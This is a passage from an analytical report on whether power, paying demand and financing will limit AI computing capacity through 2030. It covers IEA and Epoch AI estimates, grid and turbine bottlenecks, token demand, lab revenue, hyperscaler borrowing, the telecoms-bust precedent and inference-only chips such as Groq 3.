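| All data centres, electricity used | 485 TWh | 1,000 TWh | 515 TWh |
| All data centres, average power | 55 GW | 114 GW | 59 GW |
| AI data centres, if they take three-quarters of the increase | | | 44 GW |

Sources disagree on what the three-quarters share measures. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) applies it to the growth in electricity use, but 东方财富网 applies it to new investment, which the IEA puts at about $4 trillion by 2030. The IEA also projected in April that AI-focused data centres would triple their electricity use by 2030. If that tripling accounts for three-quarters (386 TWh) of the extra 515 TWh, these sites used about 193 TWh in 2025, or 22 GW on average, and would average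 66 GW in 2030. These figures are plausible, though the one for 2025 is probably a little high, since it would mean that AI accounted for nearly all of that year's growth in data-centre demand.

The world can generate enough electricity for data centres. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output alone will grow by about 1,000 TWh every year to 2030, so a single year's growth would match what data centres will use in 2030. Data centres are still hard to supply because developers put them close together, want the power within two years and need it day and night.

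### Why other estimates are higher

Estimates of how much power data centres use now differ. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)*, from the industry body IDCA, puts the world total at 67.7 GW, up 36% in two years. The IEA's figure for 2025 is about a fifth lower. IDCA's figure is more recent and draws on private information from operators as well as official statistics. But its growth rate is close to the IEA's. If IDCA's total kept growing 17% a year, it would reach about 125 GW in 2030, a tenth above the IEA's 114 GW.

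Estimates based on chip sales give much higher numbers for 2030, though they agree with the IEA today. The calculation for the end of 2026 runs as follows:

1. Designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. At an assumed 950 W each, allowing for a mix of old and new chips, these need 19 GW of IT power.
2. They will sell about 30 million more in 2026. At 800 W each, these need 24 GW, for a total of 43 GW.
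3. Cooling and other overhead, at 1.3 times IT power, raise the total to 56 GW.
4. If a fifth of the chips are still waiting for installation, the rest need 45 GW.
5. If the sites draw 70% of their peak on average, they use about 31 GW.

The IEA's path from 22 GW to 66 GW passes through about 27 GW in 2026, so the two methods roughly agree for that year, but they diverge afterwards. If the chips sold each year had the same total power draw, and all chips sold before 2026 were retired by mid-2030, the chips running at that point would use about 90 GW, or 40% more than the IEA's path allows. Any growth in sales would widen the gap. Even at 200 W per H100e, the 270 million H100e that memory supply might allow in 2030 alone would need 54 GW.

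The gap exists mainly because the IEA expects shortages to hold the build-out back. It says that bottlenecks have made faster growth before 2030 less likely despite booming investment, and that demand after 2030 could exceed its central projection. Its projection for 2030 has barely changed while chip sales have surged. It was 950 TWh in April 2026, close to the path in the IEA's 2025 report, and is now about 1,000 TWh. Either many of the chips that factories could make will lack power, or the IEA's projection is too low.

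Totals of announced projects are higher still, but developers will never build many of them. A developer may propose the same project in several places and build it wherever power is available first. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts (MW) each announced since early 2021. North America accounts for 80% of the power proposed in 2025.

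### How fast builders work

Epoch AI tracks large sites with satellite images, permits and company statements. When it knows which chips a site holds, it estimates IT power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise it infers IT power from the cooling equipment visible on the roofs and grounds. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

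Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest operating site in September 2026, at an estimated 946 MW, but New Carlisle had passed it by November. The table shows Epoch AI's November estimates of IT power for the leading sites.

| Site | User | Current IT power | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX and others | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
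| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | below 1,531 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft and OpenAI | below 824 MW | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | below 824 MW | 1,750 MW (2028) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | below 824 MW | 1,632 MW (2028) |

New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 is smaller than the likely error in either estimate. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

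The fastest projects take well under two years. Epoch AI's first entry for Colossus 2, in February 2025, shows no working chips. By October the site had about 280,000 H100e, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million in July 2026. Hyperion is slower, and is expected to take about three years. Epoch AI recorded no working chips there in December 2024, still expects none in December 2026, and projects 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

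Plans for 2028 fall short of the recent trend. If the IT power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3,600 MW by the spring of 2028, but the largest site planned for that date, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 2,263 MW. Epoch AI includes only sites where construction has started, so a project that starts construction in early 2027 could still narrow the gap.

The IEA's projection depends on sites like these. The agency counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). At an average of 70% of peak, they would draw about 35 GW, which is most of the 44 GW increase. If developers dropped or delayed a third of that capacity, smaller sites would have to supply nearly half of the increase.

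### What takes longest

Most large data centres need a new grid connection. The utility first studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, then adds any capacity they lack, and projects queue for both steps. BusinessGhana's *Data centers now attract more investment than finding new oil supplies* quotes the IEA's warning that these queues are often already long, and half of the planned data centres will need at least 200 MW each. Dominion Energy, which serves most of Northern Virginia, said in 2024 that its largest new customers could wait up to seven years.

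A new long-distance transmission line takes four to eight years in rich countries, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), so a line that a utility starts planning in 2027 may not be ready by 2030. According to IEA figures reported in Energize's *Rising electricity demand exposes global grid investment shortfall*, over 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, and annual spending on grids, now about $400 billion, would have to rise by about half. The queue includes solar farms, wind farms and batteries as well as data centres, so it does not measure the demand from AI.

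Transformers, which convert grid power to a voltage the site can use, are also scarce. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large one at 128 weeks, about two and a half years. Eastmoney's *IEA预警电力需求急剧上升 未来数据中心供电模式和技术风向是啥* (2026) cites reports that nearly half of the US data centres planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation, partly for lack of transformers, power supplies and batteries. That figure covers all planned data centres, including speculative ones, so it doesn't mean half the AI capacity under construction is late.

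Gas turbines matter most in the United States, where natural gas should supply around 60% of data centres' electricity by 2030, according to Kitson. Worldwide turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers, said in December 2025 that its orders and reservations stretched into 2029. A buyer who orders now may not get a large turbine until just before 2030. The IEA's June 2026 slides, *Key questions on energy and AI*, chart the delays for turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging on a scale that runs to six years.

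Permits usually take less time to get than equipment. Under the US Clean Air Act, regulators have a year to decide on a complete application for a large new source of pollution, such as a gas plant. Preparing the application and defending the permit in court can add to that. xAI initially avoided the wait by running Colossus 1 on mobile gas turbines in 2024, and in 2025 the civil rights group NAACP threatened to sue it for operating them without air permits.

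Labour shortages are harder to measure. Much of the work of building a data centre is electrical, and an apprentice electrician in the United States usually trains for four to five years, so employers can't quickly add qualified staff. They can pay crews to travel and work longer hours, as the fastest projects do, but this takes them away from other sites and from the utilities.

Local opposition has become a common reason for delay. Residents object to noise, water use, gas turbines and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of US data centres that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of these projects were only delayed, and developers could often move them, so opposition probably affects where companies build more than how much. The IEA says data centres need not raise electricity prices where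 a region has spare supply, but they can where the grid needs expensive new equipment.

### Where plans exceed the grid

Planned data centres would need far more power than grids can now support in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, according to Asianet Newsable's account of the IEA outlook. 东方财富网 reports that in some of the main growth markets, the proposed data centres would, if all were built, need more electricity than total peak demand there today.

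Britain faces a similar problem. The 140 data centres proposed there could need 50 GW, about 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. If utilities built for all 140, customers would end up paying for some lines that nobody used, but waiting to see which projects were real would delay them all. The IEA recommends managing connection queues more strictly so that serious projects don't wait behind speculative ones.

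### Ways round the grid

The most direct way to avoid the queue is to generate power on site. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Its satellite tracking shows that about a fifth of such US projects had started clearing land or building by spring 2026. Uptime Intelligence finds that developers of the largest proposed campuses, which would need several gigawatts each, plan to run them entirely off the grid.

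Off-grid sites need spare generators because they have no grid to fall back on when a turbine breaks down or needs maintenance. The IEA estimates that they need 30% to 70% more capacity than their load, so a data centre drawing 1 GW needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. If the IEA's 15 to 27 GW is generator capacity, it could reliably serve about 9 to 21 GW of load, or a fifth to a half of the extra 44 GW for AI. On-site plants avoid the wait for a grid connection but still have to wait for turbines. Smaller engines and turbines arrive sooner but usually burn more fuel for each unit of electricity.

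Companies can also use less grid power when demand peaks. Utilities size their networks for a few very hot or cold hours a year, so they have unused capacity the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) estimates that the US grid could take on about 76 GW of new load without new power plants if the new customers cut their annual use by an average of 0.25%, equal to about 22 hours at full power. The estimate covers generation but not the capacity of local lines, so it overstates what a utility in a crowded area could connect. Even so, a company would gain a great deal if giving up those 22 hours a year let it start two years earlier.

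Utilities in some places already offer "non-firm" connections, which customers get sooner if they agree to cut their load when asked. Inference suits these agreements fairly well because an operator can send requests to another region, delay work that nobody is waiting for, or run the chips more slowly for a few hours.

Batteries let a data centre keep running while it draws less power from the grid. They also smooth the power draw of AI servers, which repeatedly swings by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second and can disturb the grid or an on-site plant. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Because batteries only store energy, they can cover a shortage lasting a few hours but not a permanent one.

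Some developers are building abroad. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI, will have about 250,000 H100e in December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028. A site at Nusajaya in Malaysia was due to have about 490,000 by October 2026, and one at Sines in Portugal should have a similar amount a year later. Together the three would hold about 3 million H100e, equal to a few weeks of global sales at the 2026 rate. Overseas sites depend on US export licences for the chips, and the IEA notes that data centres have become targets in conflict zones.

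### Are chips sitting unused for want of power?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company's biggest problem was power, not a surplus of computing. He said Microsoft had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to a power supply. In an article on the IEA outlook, Morales likewise called power grids, not AI chips, the real bottleneck. But in January 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei said cloud companies had told him that silicon was the constraint. Nadella and Wei were describing particular companies at particular times, so they could both be right.

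No public source counts idle chips, and Epoch AI's site tracker does not observe chips in warehouses. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of Epoch AI's notes on its method, gives 5.2 million H100e working at the tracked sites in March 2026, against 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025. The difference of 15 million is not a count of idle chips, because Epoch AI had concentrated on the largest sites and simply assumed that chips take three months to go from sale to use. By September, after Epoch AI had added more sites, the tracker's coverage had risen from 26% to 44% of the world's AI computing power.

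Data centre capacity appears to have grown about as fast as the power needed by the chips sold, so a large and growing stockpile of uninstalled chips looks unlikely. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of AI factories more than tripled in the 18 months to April 2026, or grew at least 2.1 times a year. The arithmetic speed of all chips sold grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, but the power they need grew only about 2.2 or 2.3 times, because newer chips use less power for the same speed. The comparison is rough, since the IEA tracks only specialised AI sites and the two periods differ.

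Buyers also have strong reasons not to stockpile chips. A chip that costs $30,000 and lasts five years loses about $500 in value each month, whether or not it runs. Customers would probably not have paid Micron large deposits on future memory if they already had many unused accelerators. TSMC's visits to customers' sites also make a stockpile less likely.

Some chips are probably waiting for power beyond the roughly three months that installation normally takes. If the average delay were six months, the extra three would leave about 5 million of the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026 idle. That is a reasonable upper limit on the evidence so far, and owners would still switch on most of those chips within a few months. The risk grows later in the decade, when each year's chips will need more power than the previous year's and companies will have used up the sites that were easiest to connect.

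## Will paying demand support the build-out?

Companies will buy as many accelerators as factories can make and grids can power only if they expect customers to pay for the output. Demand will probably support fast growth in the fleet through 2027. For that growth to continue after 2027, AI revenue would have to keep roughly doubling every year, and lenders, who became nervous in late 2026, would have to keep lending.

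### How expected revenue turns into chip orders

Data centre owners pay for capacity years before customers do. Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors that about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking, which last about six years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the rest went on data centres, which last 7 to 40 years.

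The table spreads $50 billion over those lifetimes. It assumes that buildings last 20 years and electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The interest rates, 5.75% and 8.5%, come from two parts of a 2026 loan for Anthropic's chips.

| Yearly cost of a 1 GW site | Interest at 5.75% | Interest at 8.5% | 5.75%, but chips last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $5.4 billion | $5.4 billion | $10.8 billion |
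| Buildings | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Interest in the first year | $2.9 billion | $4.3 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $9.8 billion | $11.2 billion | $15.2 billion |

The site has to earn about $10 billion a year, roughly 20% of what it cost. Higher interest rates raise that $10 billion by a seventh. If buyers expect new chips to make the old ones worthless in three years, the amount rises by more than half, so their expectations about the next generation of chips matter more than interest rates.

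Shortages push orders up because buyers who fear missing out sign early. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. Shortages also hide weakening demand. SK Hynix has requests for twice the memory it can make, so it could lose many customers before its sales fell.

### How many tokens do customers want?

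Epoch AI estimates demand at May 2026 prices to be 200 million to 4 billion generated tokens per second. It thinks demand is growing about tenfold a year, while serving capacity for a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. On those figures, demand would soon exceed supply, if it had not already.

The range comes from software engineers, the heaviest users. There are about 30 million worldwide, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow used AI daily, which gives about 14 million people. Epoch AI then assumed that all of them used AI as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple:

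- Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. At 25 prompt tokens for each generated one, that is about 1 million generated tokens per person per day.
- Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day. That buys about 5 million generated tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from the much cheaper Kimi K2.6.

Multiplying each figure by 14 million people shows how much money the estimate assumes.

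| | Meta's average use | Apple's limit, Opus 4.7 | Apple's limit, Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per person per day | 1 million | 5 million | 25 million |
| Tokens per second, all 14 million | 160 million | 810 million | 4 billion |
| Spending over 250 working days | $42–210 billion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

The low end is believable. It would cost between $42 billion at Kimi's prices and $210 billion at Opus's, and the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. The high end would require engineers alone to spend about five times what all customers spend today, and it is based on everyone reaching a spending limit.

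Google's token counts are the best evidence of growth. The company reported 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Its volume therefore rose nearly fiftyfold in the first year and less than sevenfold in the second. Many of these tokens go into search summaries, which users don't pay for.

Token counts overstate the growth in work too. An agent that takes 50 steps in a session of 100,000 tokens may send the whole session to the model at each step, which counts as 5 million tokens. Most of those tokens are read from the KV cache and take the server little computation. Epoch AI adds that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the growth comes from small, cheap models, and that falling prices have increased use.

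Small changes in these growth rates can shift the date when demand outgrows capacity by years. Suppose demand starts at a fifth of capacity. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand catches up in 18 months. If demand grows sevenfold and capacity 4.6-fold, the recent rate for agent work, it takes nearly four years.

Total use was still well below the theoretical ceiling in early 2026. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View of about 5 billion tokens per second worldwide, including prompts. If every request had the long prompts typical of agents, that would be about 39 million generated tokens per second, or 8% of the 500 million that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce. But only 10% to 40% of the chips sold are serving users at an average moment, so use would be 20% to 80% of what those active chips could produce. The same calculation for short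 requests gives 7% to 28%, so any shortage would affect agents long before chat.

### What rationing and revenue show

Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours in spring 2026 and offered incentives to use its models at quieter times. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that the downtime drove some business clients to competitors.

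Usage limits are weaker evidence of a chip shortage than they look. A subscriber on a flat $20 monthly plan who uses the model ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much but pays no more. A provider with plenty of chips would still limit that customer. An expert explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that this is why limits mostly apply to monthly plans. Providers also reduce their chip use by sending simple questions to smaller models.

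What companies pay for hardware is better evidence. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought about half of its computing at higher short-term prices, presumably because cheaper capacity wasn't available. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Microsoft spent less than planned that quarter because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

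Cloud revenue also rose quickly. In the third quarter it grew 39% from a year earlier at Amazon's AWS, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Their combined revenue was about $110 billion, $39 billion more than a year earlier. A large part of the increase may come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose computing bills rose by perhaps $16 billion a quarter over the year. Some of that money came from investors rather than customers, and some went to other suppliers.

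The labs' revenue is the strongest evidence of paying demand. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, and almost no company of that size has ever grown as fast. The total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of tokens sold through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

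The jump has two possible explanations, according to You and Bye. Coding agents may have become good enough around the end of 2025 to set off one burst of adoption, as ChatGPT did in 2023. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold that year, and its growth then slowed to threefold. Alternatively, each new level of ability may open another market. Growth shows faint signs of slowing, as combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again.

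AI revenue is much lower outside the United States. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

### The case for a glut

Supply may be growing faster than paying demand. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates from projected HBM shipments that the hardware added from 2025 to 2027 could run tens or hundreds of millions of agents using the best models. If 20% of that hardware served paying customers at the per-token prices developers now charge for API access, it would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

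Prices would have to fall by 62% to 81% for the two figures to match, assuming customers bought all the tokens. Such a fall would not be unusual. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. At that rate, prices would fall by about 78% between October 2026 and the end of 2027.

That does not settle the matter, because prices fell partly as developers learned to get the same quality from less hardware. If a model needs half the hardware per token, the same chips can produce twice as many tokens, so halving the price leaves revenue per chip unchanged. Customers would have to buy far more tokens to keep the chips busy, but they may well do so. Amazon said that the number of tokens processed on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, rose nearly 17-fold in a year, while spending by its top 500 customers rose nearly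 sevenfold. If those customers are typical, the average price per token fell by about 60%.

Developers also charge far more than the models cost to run. If competition pushed prices down to Anthropic's serving costs, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate would earn $0.4 trillion to $0.8 trillion, less than the trend in revenue. Their figure therefore assumes full use at today's high margins, and owners could recover their costs with much less revenue.

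The revenue needed to support the build-out depends on what the hardware cost. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will spend about $730 billion in 2026 and perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Recovering 20% of that each year would take about $350 billion annually. The present revenue of $200 billion would not cover this. If revenue reaches $1 trillion, as the trend suggests, it would cover it nearly three times over, although AI developers also have to pay for research, salaries and older hardware.

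The same method gives a rough test for 2030:

1. Suppose chip sales in H100e double every year and the cost of each H100e falls 30% a year. Capital spending then grows 40% a year, from $730 billion in 2026 to $2.8 trillion in 2030.
2. Spending over the five years adds up to about $8 trillion.
3. At 20% a year, the owners need about $1.6 trillion in 2030.
4. If half of AI revenue goes on hardware, customers must spend $3.2 trillion, or 16 times what they spend today.

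Revenue would have to double every year for four years, to $3.2 trillion. That is slower growth than in any recent year, but $3.2 trillion is almost 3% of the current world economy. These totals are rough because the test leaves out spending by smaller companies and counts some warehouses and offices as AI hardware. Advertising revenue will also pay for some of the hardware. Meta told investors that its AI model, Muse, is very expensive to run and that it expects to cut the cost more than tenfold within a year, which it needs to do before Muse can make a profit.

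### Who pays until the revenue arrives

The four largest spenders invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. At the start of 2026, Wall Street expected the big cloud companies to spend about $485 billion on AI that year, and by July it expected about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Three of the four largest spenders now spend more than their businesses bring in.

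| Company | Capital spending, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Planned spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Free cash flow is the money a company's operations bring in, less what it pays for buildings and equipment. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of these four and Oracle and found that this spending was growing 70% a year and operating cash only 23%. On those trends, the five companies' spending overtakes their operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. The trends had this happening at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta later that year, but it happened sooner at both, partly because of one-off costs. Alphabet, for instance, paid a $5.2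 billion EU fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell.

All these companies remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its life. But they can no longer increase their spending without outside money. By June 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised $255 billion by selling bonds and new shares, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). The credit rating agency S&P expects six large spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

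In November, the Bank of England forecast that the big technology companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank put their debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one market could spread to others more easily. The borrowing may also be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make AI companies' loans more expensive.

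A deal for Anthropic is an example of "circular" financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how a company created for the deal borrowed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of the debt and would owe up to $29 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. Developers are using another $15.2 billion of debt to build five data centres for Anthropic's systems, and Google backs the rent in a similar way.

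These guarantees make loans cheaper but concentrate the losses. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a major customer and have to repay that customer's lenders at the same time. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW by 2028, which would take roughly $690 billion at the price of the first deal.

Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Investors had lent nearly $50 billion, including $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not guarantee, for a project that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. The Information, however, calls capital the main bottleneck, based on the needs of smaller cloud companies such as Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which have less cash and weaker credit than Google.

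Both can be right, and events since August have widened the gap between strong and weak borrowers. US interest rates rose in late summer. On 5 November, after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections raised fears of limits on data centres, the Nasdaq 100 was heading for a one-day loss of more than $2 trillion. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a* (2026) reported that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the US data centre capacity due in 2028. Share prices had partly recovered by the end of the month.

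If all lenders withdrew, the build-out would probably level off before it collapsed. The four largest companies together could have covered nearly 90% of their third-quarter spending themselves, leaving a shortfall of about $26 billion, if they had stopped paying dividends and buying back shares. Smaller cloud companies would have to stop building much sooner.

### What a bust would leave behind

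The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is the closest precedent. American companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre because they believed internet traffic would keep doubling every few months. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their products, much as Broadcom now guarantees loans for TPUs. Traffic did grow, but more slowly than expected, and better equipment let each fibre carry far more of it. By 2002 analysts estimated that companies were using only about 3% to 5% of the long-distance fibre.

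US telecoms companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003, and Lucent and Nortel cut more than half their staff. Global Crossing, which had spent over $10 billion on a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and its new owner paid $250 million for a majority stake. But the cables stayed in the ground, and buyers who had paid almost nothing for them could sell capacity cheaply. Over the next decade, that capacity carried broadband and online video.

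The AI build-out is about as large relative to the economy as the telecoms boom was. Epoch AI puts US investment in data centres, hardware and networking for computing at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Unlike most of the fibre laid in the telecoms boom, which never carried any traffic, the AI hardware is being used by customers now, and AI companies are paying extra for chips at short notice.

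Fibre also lasts for decades, so a cable that waited five years for customers was still nearly as useful. An accelerator left idle that long would have lost most of its useful life, and newer chips would do the same work with a fraction of the electricity. Owners would therefore have strong reasons to rent out idle chips immediately at whatever price they could get.

Once an owner has bought the hardware, the only large cost it can avoid by switching off is electricity, about $0.6 billion of the $9.8 billion a year in the earlier example. Prices could fall by about 90% and the owner would still lose less by running the chips than by shutting them down. If the owner went bankrupt, creditors would sell the racks to someone else. So a bust would make running AI cheaper for a few years, and the number of agents working could rise even as chip orders fell.

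The effect on the 2030 fleet would come from the chips that companies didn't buy. The table starts from 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, with 30 million sold in 2026 and 60 million in 2027. It does not subtract retired chips.

| Fleet at year end (million H100e) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales keep doubling | 110 | 230 | 470 | 950 |
| Spending stays flat from 2028, and sales grow 40% a year as chips improve | 110 | 194 | 312 | 476 |
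| Sales halve in 2028 and stay there | 110 | 140 | 170 | 200 |

Even in the worst case, the fleet in 2030 is about four times as large as at the end of 2026, or 3.6 times if owners have scrapped everything sold before 2026. But it is only about a fifth as large as it would have been without the bust. A levelling off, rather than a bust, would reduce the 2030 fleet by about half.

A bust in 2028 would be hard to reverse before 2030. SK Hynix and TSMC, both already cautious about expanding, would postpone new factories if orders fell. If demand returned in 2029, the capacity to meet it would not exist. A loss of confidence in 2027 would take longer to show, because memory buyers are bound by existing contracts.

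## How much capacity will inference-specific chips add?

Inference-only chips will probably add little to the number of AI agents the world can run by 2030. Most of them need the same high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging and wafers as Nvidia's GPUs, and those without HBM hold too little data to serve many long sessions. They can make each session much faster, and some produce more tokens per watt, which helps where power is the limit. In late 2026 they are a tiny share of the AI chips in use, not counting Google's and Amazon's chips, most of which also train models.

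### What a chip can leave out if it never trains

Training adjusts each parameter by tiny amounts many thousands of times, and low-precision numbers would round many of those changes away. Inference leaves the parameters fixed, so it can use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits shrinks the multiplier circuit to roughly a quarter of its area. General-purpose GPUs now have 4-bit modes too, so a dedicated chip saves only the area taken up by circuits for longer numbers.

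The balance between arithmetic and memory matters more. Memory limits decode, so a chip built for decode needs less arithmetic for each byte it can read. The table compares Nvidia's general-purpose Rubin with Jalapeño, OpenAI's inference chip, and Groq 3, which Nvidia sells for decode. The figures come from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* and Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents*.

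| Chip | Peak operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 35 quadrillion (4-bit) | 22 TB/s | 1,600 |
| Jalapeño | 13.4 quadrillion (4-bit) | 15.4 TB/s | 870 |
| Groq 3 | 1.2 quadrillion (8-bit) | 150 TB/s | 8 |

Designers can specialize further by building separate chips for prefill and decode. Groq 3 is heavily specialized for decode. Most of its bandwidth would go unused during prefill, which does thousands of operations for each byte read from memory.

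### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Groq, a start-up, designed its processors around on-chip SRAM instead of HBM. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, in a $20 billion deal, according to Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026). 3DTested's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes* (2026) reports that Samsung makes the resulting chip, Groq 3, on a 4 nm process. Nvidia (2026) announced full production in August, with the cloud company Nebius as the chip's first customer, but has not published volumes.

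Each Groq 3 chip has only 500 MB of memory, according to Nvidia, and a rack holds 256 of them. Fitting the 500 GB model used in earlier examples takes these steps:

1. The weights alone need 1,000 chips, or four racks. Those racks hold 512 GB, which leaves room for the KV caches of just two sessions of 128,000 tokens.
2. Serving 100 such sessions takes 950 GB, or 1,900 chips. That means eight racks with 2,048 chips, which have room for about 116 sessions.
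3. Four of Nvidia's GB300 chips hold 1,152 GB, enough for the same model and about 145 sessions.

Nvidia has not published a price for Groq 3. Even at $1,000 a chip, the eight racks would cost about $2 million. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 costs $38,000 to $49,000, so four would cost $150,000 to $200,000. The Groq system would therefore cost about twelve times as much for a similar number of sessions.

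The Groq chips would have to make up for that with speed. The GB300s can generate at most about 31 tokens per second for each of 116 long sessions. The Groq chips would need to generate about 370 per session to match the GB300s' cost per token. Their speed would be limited by arithmetic and the time it takes to pass results among 2,000 chips, rather than by memory, since they could read all the weights and caches in about three microseconds. If an agent spends half its time waiting for tools, the speed needed to break even doubles, because its cache occupies expensive memory the whole time.

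Nvidia therefore sells Groq 3 as an addition to Rubin. SemiAnalysis (2026) describes the method as splitting attention from feed-forward work. In each layer of a model, the attention step reads the KV cache, while the feed-forward step needs only the weights. Rubin chips can keep the caches in HBM and do the attention, and Groq chips can do the feed-forward step, so four Groq racks can serve as many sessions as fit in the Rubin chips' memory.

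This pairing adds speed but hardly any room for more sessions. A rack of 72 Rubins has about 20,700 GB of memory. Moving the weights out frees 500 GB, enough for about 110 long sessions on top of the 4,500 that already fit. Each Groq rack also carries 12 TB of ordinary DDR5 memory, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* (2026). This memory could store the caches of about 2,700 agents while they wait for tools, but not while they generate text.

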